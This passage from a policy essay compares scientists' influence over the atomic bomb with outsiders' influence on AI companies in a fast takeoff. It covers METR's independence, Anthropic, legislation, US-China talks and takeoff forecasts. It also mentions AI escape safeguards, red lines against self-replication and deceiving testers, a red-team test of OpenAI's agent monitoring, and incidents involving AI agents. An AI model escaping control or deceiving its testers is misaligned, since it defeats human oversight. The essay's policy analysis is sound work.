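METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify it. METR refuses cash from the companies but accepts tokens that could be worth millions of dollars. It also grew out of a research group financed by the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. The foundation's former head works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges concedes that METR has mostly cut its ties to the foundation, but it recently received $10 million from a program at the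 RAND Corporation that the foundation had funded.

METR also had only about 35 employees when Gyges wrote, while Anthropic had thousands. Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors, who work for the government. Gyges considers this much less important than the personal ties, but thinks the comparison with banking is so misleading that the arrangement could obstruct real regulation.

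The November assessment supports this last objection. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. The check would have helped outsiders judge whether the company was acting on Amodei's essay. METR could report that Anthropic had dropped the check but could not carry it out. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR noted that criticizing a company's redactions could affect METR's future access.

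METR's published work is its best answer to the charge of bias. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR told the public that the company had understated the acceleration. METR's main estimate is weaker evidence of independence, because rapid progress can attract investors as well as alarm them, and Amodei had already announced it. Gyges's point about money also looks less serious now than the point about authority. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and it works with several companies. It could therefore survive losing Anthropic, much as JASON survived losing the Pentagon research office that had managed its contract.

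In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a different case for outside evaluators, though not in reply to Gyges. Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can compare a company's books with accepted rules, but AI evaluators have no such rules yet. They first need to make evidence public so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards. On this view, METR is useful because it can report what it finds, even though it has no power to give orders. By the same standard, its November assessment fell well short, because other researchers cannot examine most of its best evidence.

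### Outside findings that changed what a company did

A review METR published in May 2026 led Anthropic to plan changes to a safety report. Anthropic had concluded in February that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed too few employees and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the danger that AI might greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR based its agreement instead on its own tests and on the lack of any public sign that the model could automate a key field.

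METR then reviewed the changes Anthropic intended to make and expected the company to publish a revised version. The review therefore probably improved Anthropic's public argument, though nothing suggests it changed how Anthropic trained or released a model. Anthropic's August report discussed partial acceleration, the danger whose omission METR had pointed out in February. METR's criticism may have prompted this, but by then the acceleration was hard to ignore.

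A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks and reported weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its live systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

The July incidents seem to have had a larger effect than any evaluator's report. Both OpenAI and Anthropic later said they had slowed some training to improve safety. Actual break-ins were probably harder for the companies to ignore than a warning that they could happen. METR's staff helped explain the OpenAI incident by publishing a short investigation of how the AI agents had behaved, and on September 30 METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about it to the US Senate.

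### Statements by employees and critics

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement on slowing AI development. A copy of the list of signatories made on July 28 (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, though their employers were listed.

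The statement had more than sixteen times as many signatures as Szilard's 1945 petition, and no official could withhold it. Its influence is hard to judge because its signatories included people with real authority, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Six weeks later Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title and a similar demand, but he had already signed the statement, so it cannot have changed his mind. He may have learned from it that many employees, including those of rival companies, would support a slower pace.

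Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, responded favorably to Amodei's essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should set its own pace at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. METR's assessment cannot show whether Anthropic slowed down after September, because it compares the whole year to October 2026 with an earlier period.

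A harsher appeal came from outside the companies on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) summarizes the complaint that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also objected that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By November 24 the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, according to the Center's newsletter *AISN #86*.

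The listing went ahead as planned and raised a record of about $81 billion. The statement came too late to stop it, and investors were unlikely to be moved by a complaint that a company was moving too fast. The statement may have done more to damage Anthropic's reputation as the careful developer, which helps it recruit researchers and influence lawmakers, but two weeks is too short to tell.

### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

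President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to Chan and Huamani. By mid-October Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge gives evaluators some political backing, since a company that expelled them would be breaking a public promise to the White House. But it leaves largely open how much evaluators will see, and it still lets each company choose its own evaluators.

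The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress, would go further by creating licensed bodies, called Independent Verification Organizations, to judge whether companies' safety plans keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman and Hadfield, who support the bill, hope it would also create a profession of independent AI inspectors. They argue that Boeing cannot decide alone whether its planes are fit to fly, and that drug companies do not have the final say on their own trials. They think METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the large audit firms already have much of the expertise needed.

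A license would give evaluators a standing that no company could take away, which answers part of Gyges's objection. It would not by itself make them independent, because they would have a reason to be lenient if companies could choose among competing evaluators and pay them. Cotra's difficulty would also remain, because Congress would be asking evaluators to certify that risks were acceptable before researchers had agreed on how to measure them.

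The bill was still a proposal in August. In November, Amodei (2026) was still setting out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and listed steps Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards them. METR could therefore work inside Anthropic only with the company's consent.

### Talks between American and Chinese AI scientists

A company or country that slows down must worry about rivals that don't, and many of the strongest rivals to American AI companies are in China. Since October 2023 Western and Chinese scientists have discussed this problem in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings similar to Pugwash. The conveners of the first meeting, in England, were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

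At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Others would bar systems from seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks or deceiving the people who test them. The scientists met again in Venice that September and in Shanghai in July 2025, where they called for red lines that countries could verify.

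Verification is harder for AI than it was for nuclear tests. Seismologists could detect an underground explosion from hundreds of kilometers away, but METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was contributing to Anthropic's research, and was still unsure. The Chinese government would need similar access to check an American promise, but Anthropic would not even let METR publish its best evidence because rivals might learn from it.

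The scientists' statements do not bind any government. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement came out of official talks, and there is no public evidence that the scientists' meetings led to it. Any influence the scientists have had may stay hidden for years, as Millionshchikov's change of mind did.

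## What the historical cases suggest for a fast AI takeoff

Samo Burja, a political analyst, and Zachary Lerangis, an entrepreneur, studied how Szilard, Bohr and their colleagues failed to control the atomic bomb. They concluded that to influence decisions reliably, "you must yourself be the decision-maker". *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb* (Langosco, 2022) reviewed their study for readers worried about AI. If Burja and Lerangis are right, people who want to influence an AI takeoff should try to run an AI company or a government department, because companies and governments are liable to ignore everyone else.

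### Does reliable influence require authority?

Their argument needs four premises:

1. Szilard and Bohr had prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people.
2. They still failed to win scientists a say in the project, to prevent the attack on Japan or to bring about international control.
3. They failed because they had no authority over the decisions.
4. Scientists in a similar position elsewhere would fail for the same reason.

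The wartime record supports the claims about the scientists' standing and their failures. It gives less support to the explanation that they failed because they lacked authority, since officials with authority made similar requests and lost too. Stimson, the Secretary of War, could not get Japan a warning about the bomb. Three of the five atomic energy commissioners voted against developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but Truman approved it. McNamara could not persuade Johnson to stop bombing North Vietnam. Burja and Lerangis could answer that none of these officials had the final say, but then their rule would apply only to presidents and prime ministers and be of little use to anyone else.

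A commenter on Langosco's review suggested instead that Szilard and Bohr had attempted something very hard. The commenter pointed to scientists and other experts who had succeeded with no more influence than Szilard and Bohr, and thought those experts' conclusions had suited governments better. One of the examples, the 1975 Asilomar conference, fits Burja and Lerangis's rule fairly well, because the biologists who agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering also ran the laboratories that would follow them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a better counterexample because the chemists who raised the alarm had no power to ban anything. But they could publish their evidence, and the treaty came 13 years after their first warning.

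Outsiders to secret programs have succeeded too, as Frisch and Peierls did in 1940 and Meselson probably did over toxins in 1970. These cases don't refute Burja and Lerangis's claim that outsiders can't "reliably" influence such programs, since no outsider in the record repeatedly persuaded reluctant governments. But a person deciding whether to try doesn't need reliable influence, because even a 10 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe can be worth years of work.

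Langosco was not fully convinced by the strong claim but accepted a weaker one, that anyone who wants influence needs to understand the institution involved well. Lerangis's own account of Vannevar Bush, in Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), is good evidence for the weaker claim. By 1940 Bush had left MIT to run a research institute in Washington. He wanted a new agency for weapons research that would report directly to the president, so he first won over key people in the military, Congress and the administration. Harry Hopkins then prepared Roosevelt, and Bush got his approval in less than ten minutes. Bush later admitted that critics were right to call it "an end run". He gained authority by persuading people who already had it, which the strong claim suggests is nearly impossible.

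Once in charge, Bush stopped others from doing the same. When a scientist in England urged Conant to speed up fission research in early 1941, Conant cut the conversation short because the man was going outside official channels. Bush set aside an unofficial copy of the MAUD report and went to Roosevelt only when the official one arrived months later. Lerangis calls this close to farce but thinks it made sense. Bush and Conant were sorting through a flood of proposals that all promised to help win the war, and they needed their staff to respect the chain of command.

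Szilard never learned to work this way. Byrnes recalled that Szilard's manner and "his desire to participate in policymaking" made a bad impression on him when they met in 1945. But understanding the institution does not guarantee success. Sir John Anderson knew the British government thoroughly, and Churchill still rejected his plan for approaching Stalin.

### How long a takeoff might last

Bush spent years in Washington before the war, but a takeoff may not leave newcomers time to learn how an AI company or a ministry works. The most detailed takeoff forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes AI becoming a superhuman programmer, then a superhuman researcher, then superintelligent, all within months in 2027.

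The group later replaced the forecasts behind that scenario with a single mathematical model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become superintelligent, meaning much better than the best people at virtually all intellectual work. The time between the two, one measure of a takeoff's length, is about a year under Kokotajlo's estimates. His colleague Eli Lifland expected AI to improve more slowly at "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth running. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, substituting Lifland's estimate of that rate into Kokotajlo's version lengthens the takeoff to 1.75 years.

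Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead revised the model in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they judged that progress had been running at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*. They also added the time a company needs to train a new AI system before it can benefit from a better method, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. Halstead thought steps missing from the model might slow the fastest cases further, but he also thought takeoffs longer than five years would be quite unlikely if AI began to speed up chip design and production.

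The starting date is even less certain than the length. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) argues against the December version on the grounds that changing one parameter could move its forecast for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. The August revision relies less on the measurement that caused this problem. Its forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

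In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments deliberately delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it.

### Which channels would have time to work

For the earlier episodes, the table compares the time from advice to decision with the two takeoff lengths in the AI Futures comparison, 12 and 21 months.

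| Episode | Time taken | Share of a 12-month takeoff | Share of a 21-month takeoff | Did the decision match the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's petition to the attack on Hiroshima, 1945 | 20 days | 5% | 3% | No |
| JASON's summary on nuclear testing to Clinton's announcement, 1995 | 26 days | 7% | 4% | Yes |
| Advisory committee's report on the hydrogen bomb to Truman's decision, 1949–50 | 93 days | 25% | 15% | No |
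| Bohr's meeting with Churchill to the Hyde Park agreement, 1944 | About 125 days | 34% | 20% | No |
| Start to finish of Nixon's biological weapons review, 1969 | About 6 months | 50% | 28% | Yes |
| May–Johnson bill to the Atomic Energy Act, 1945–46 | About 10 months | 83% | 47% | Partly |
| Frisch–Peierls memorandum to the accelerated American program, 1940–41 | About 21 months | 175% | 100% | Yes |
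| Millionshchikov's speech in Udaipur to the ABM Treaty, 1964–72 | 8 years | 800% | About 460% | Yes |

More time did not by itself make success more likely. Clinton made a decision in line with JASON's advice within a month, while opponents of the hydrogen bomb had three months and lost. The figures also include the time officials took, which may be much longer than the advice needed, as it was when Groves held up Szilard's petition.

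The faster successes depended on work done beforehand. JASON's study drew on its authors' long careers in bomb design, and Meselson had spent six years on biological weapons before Nixon's announcement. In a takeoff lasting months, outsiders would probably depend on the trust, access and evidence they had when it began. An adviser trusted by an executive could speak to them the same day, and an evaluator already inside a company could report a danger within hours. An outsider who first had to negotiate access might not get in until after the main decisions.

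Careful technical studies would be harder to fit in. METR's recent assessment at Anthropic took eleven weeks, about a fifth of a one-year takeoff, and by the end of such a study the company might have replaced the models the evaluators started with. Evaluators could publish shorter reports more often and use AI to help analyze data, but they would still need people they trusted to check the results. Congress took ten months to pass the Atomic Energy Act, even with public attention fixed on the bomb. A new AI law that took as long would pass near the end of a one-year takeoff, so a bill already drafted and debated would have a much better chance of passing in time.

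Unofficial talks like those at Pugwash would be far too slow unless the governments were already close to an agreement. The decade-long delay in *AI 2040* would give such talks enough time, but the United States and China would have to agree to it first. Talks meant to help reach that agreement would therefore have to take place mostly before the takeoff.

### Where the comparison with the bomb breaks down

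Ord advises treating the bomb's history as another traveler's account of a journey nearby, "not as a map to one’s destination." In 2022 he hoped that AI would avoid an arms race like the one over the bomb. That hope looks too optimistic now that companies are racing each other, but several other differences between AI and the bomb favor outsiders.

The companies that run the leading AI programs need customers, investors and recruits in a way that Groves did not. An outsider can threaten a company's reputation, lobby for a law against it or sue it. But the company's leaders are unelected, and they can usually refuse to meet critics or end an evaluator's access. Outsiders are probably still better off dealing with a company than with a wartime government, which could refuse them just as easily and could also prosecute them for speaking.

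Competition between developers mostly hurts outsiders who want restraint, as Szilard found when he tried to keep fission research secret in 1939. Governments have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which American officials realize they have no control over AI while the race continues, because analysts keep telling them that China would not stop if the United States did. But competition helps people who want to speed up a technology. British scientists got the American bomb program moving after Washington had neglected Szilard, and an AI researcher whose company rejects a faster method can take it to a competitor.

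AI employees are much freer to leave and to speak than Manhattan Project scientists were. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves kept looking, even after the bombs had fallen, for evidence he could use to punish Szilard. AI researchers can resign publicly and work for a rival or a nonprofit, though confidentiality agreements may limit what they reveal. Their ability to leave gives them bargaining power as long as the company needs them, but that power would shrink during a takeoff as AI did more of the research.

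Commercial secrecy makes outside advice harder to give, as official secrecy did. It is less severe than secrecy under the Espionage Act, but a company has no duty to open its archives after 25 years. Companies may also struggle to keep secrets from rivals. Ord estimates that even a group with security as tight as Los Alamos's would leak key ideas within about two months to two years. After such a leak, a company that planned to build powerful AI first and make it safe afterwards would have almost no lead left for the safety work.

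Removing information can draw attention to it. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the atomic bomb. The first version included a sentence about reactor poisoning, a problem that officials had meant to keep secret, so they cut it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and saw that the missing sentence must be important. An AI company that redacts an evaluator's report can give its rivals similar clues, which is a reason to agree before the evaluation starts on what evaluators may publish.

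The public already uses AI, whereas almost nobody outside the Manhattan Project knew about the bomb before Hiroshima. Outside researchers can test released models and publish what they find without anyone's permission. But a faster pace would make released models a poorer guide to the ones companies have internally. If a company holds each model back for three months and its research speeds up fourfold, the public's models will be behind by what used to be a year of progress. Wide use also does not guarantee public concern. *AI 2027* predicted that the public would come to see AI as more important. Its team now considers this their biggest forecasting error, because a survey they track has shown no increase, although AI seems to them much more prominent than it was a year ago.

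### State control and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government could also take control of AI development, which would make the history of the bomb a closer guide. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how a government and an AI company could come into conflict. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a supplier whose products might endanger national security. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

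The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's statements. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling against it still stood in mid-November.

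The dispute complicates Burja and Lerangis's advice to become the decision-maker. Lerangis compares Szilard to today's technology entrepreneurs and wonders whether he could have kept control of the bomb by building it in his own organization, or would have "lost a bigger fight". Anthropic's leaders decide how to build their models, but the Pentagon would not let them decide how the military uses the models. Lerangis expected something like this, and warned inventors that "when you have a useful tool, politics will come to you".

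Anthropic could at least sue, which Szilard could not, and it won once. A company would probably lose much of this freedom if the state took over its program. Officials could require clearances, restrict each researcher to a narrow task, and classify evidence that employees can now discuss. They might also appoint independent advisers with full access, as the Pentagon did with JASON, but setting up such a group during a takeoff would take scarce time.

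### Ten worried people at a careless company

Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely even if it might be working against its owners. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a company that is rushing to build powerful AI and takes little interest in misalignment, the danger that AI will pursue goals its developers did not intend. Ten employees take the danger very seriously. They have no authority over the company's plans, but its loose culture lets staff start their own projects, so the ten can act as long as the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to fire them.

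The ten could gather evidence of the danger, install safeguards that make it harder for an AI to escape, or do research towards a model that people could trust with later decisions. Shlegeris thinks their safeguards would have to use few resources, and sometimes imagines them getting 3 percent of the company's computing power. The safeguards would also have to barely disrupt other teams' work, because the company would remove anything that got in the way. People outside the company could help by developing methods that the ten could copy. Shlegeris believes that ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk.

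Most of the scientists who appealed to Churchill, Roosevelt and Truman needed a leader to change his mind. Shlegeris's ten would use the small freedom they already had and avoid asking for a decision wherever they could. Perhaps the closest precedent is from 1940, when Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold their results on graphite and plutonium, which they could do without a president's approval. This approach suits a short takeoff because it can begin at once, but it cannot stop a company from building something its leaders are determined to build.

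Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that almost every useful safeguard interferes with other people's work. He said one likely exception was a system that checks records of what AI agents have done inside the company without delaying the agents. OpenAI had internal monitoring of this general kind by 2026, though outside testers found weaknesses in it.

Shah also doubted the computing budget. Ten people would make up 1 percent of a company with about 1,000 researchers, but Ryan Greenblatt, who developed many of the ideas with Shlegeris, had argued for 3 percent of the computing power because some of the work would be useful to the company for other reasons. Shah expected less than 1 percent, perhaps 0.3 percent, because the company would value the work less than its other research. He thought the ten could still do something useful, but only if they were unusually well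 chosen. Shlegeris agreed that some of them would need political skills rare among safety researchers.

Another commenter's objections are more serious for a fast takeoff. The company could keep its teams apart, so the ten never learned which projects were dangerous. It could stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because it sees them as troublemakers. Or it could use AI to replace most of its researchers and build superintelligence in secret with a small trusted group. The ten would then know as little as most Manhattan Project workers did. Shah added that a fast-moving company of more than 1,000 people usually has poor communication even when nobody intends it.

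Far more than ten people now seem worried, judging by the July 2026 statement about slowing AI development. But the number of signatures doesn't show how many signers work on the projects that matter most, or how many would still be working on them if AI took over most of the research.

### The case for staying outside

Working inside a company can prevent a person from warning the public about it. Kokotajlo published a forecast of AI progress up to 2026 and promised a sequel, then joined OpenAI, which limited what he could say publicly about the future. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the sequel appeared only after he left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. According to the AI Futures Project, he testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. He might have neither published the sequel nor testified as an employee, though it is hard to identify a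 decision that his forecasts have changed.

An outsider can also work on problems that several companies share, and can criticize a company without worrying about a job there. In the hydrogen bomb debate, Harold Urey could speak publicly, but the government's advisers could not. The researchers who know most about an AI company may likewise be unable to answer its public claims.

Shlegeris has talked to many people who left AI companies because they thought the companies were too careless. He reports that most found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, rather than leaving mainly in protest. Another commenter counted about six people who strongly criticized OpenAI's attitude to risk when they left. Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave a company that has very few safety staff, but he does not extend this advice to Anthropic, which has many.

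Whether an employee should stay or resign depends partly on the length of the takeoff. Over several years, a former employee has time to publish research, advise lawmakers and build an organization, as Kokotajlo has done. Over a few months, inside knowledge would quickly go out of date, and a person still at the company could do more to add a safeguard or report a dangerous test. An employee can also resign later, but may not be able to return. Staying is also risky, because advisers tend to overestimate their future influence, as Primack and von Hippel warned in 1974. An employee who waits for a better moment to object may find that the company has already made its decision, as the Chicago scientists did in June 1945.
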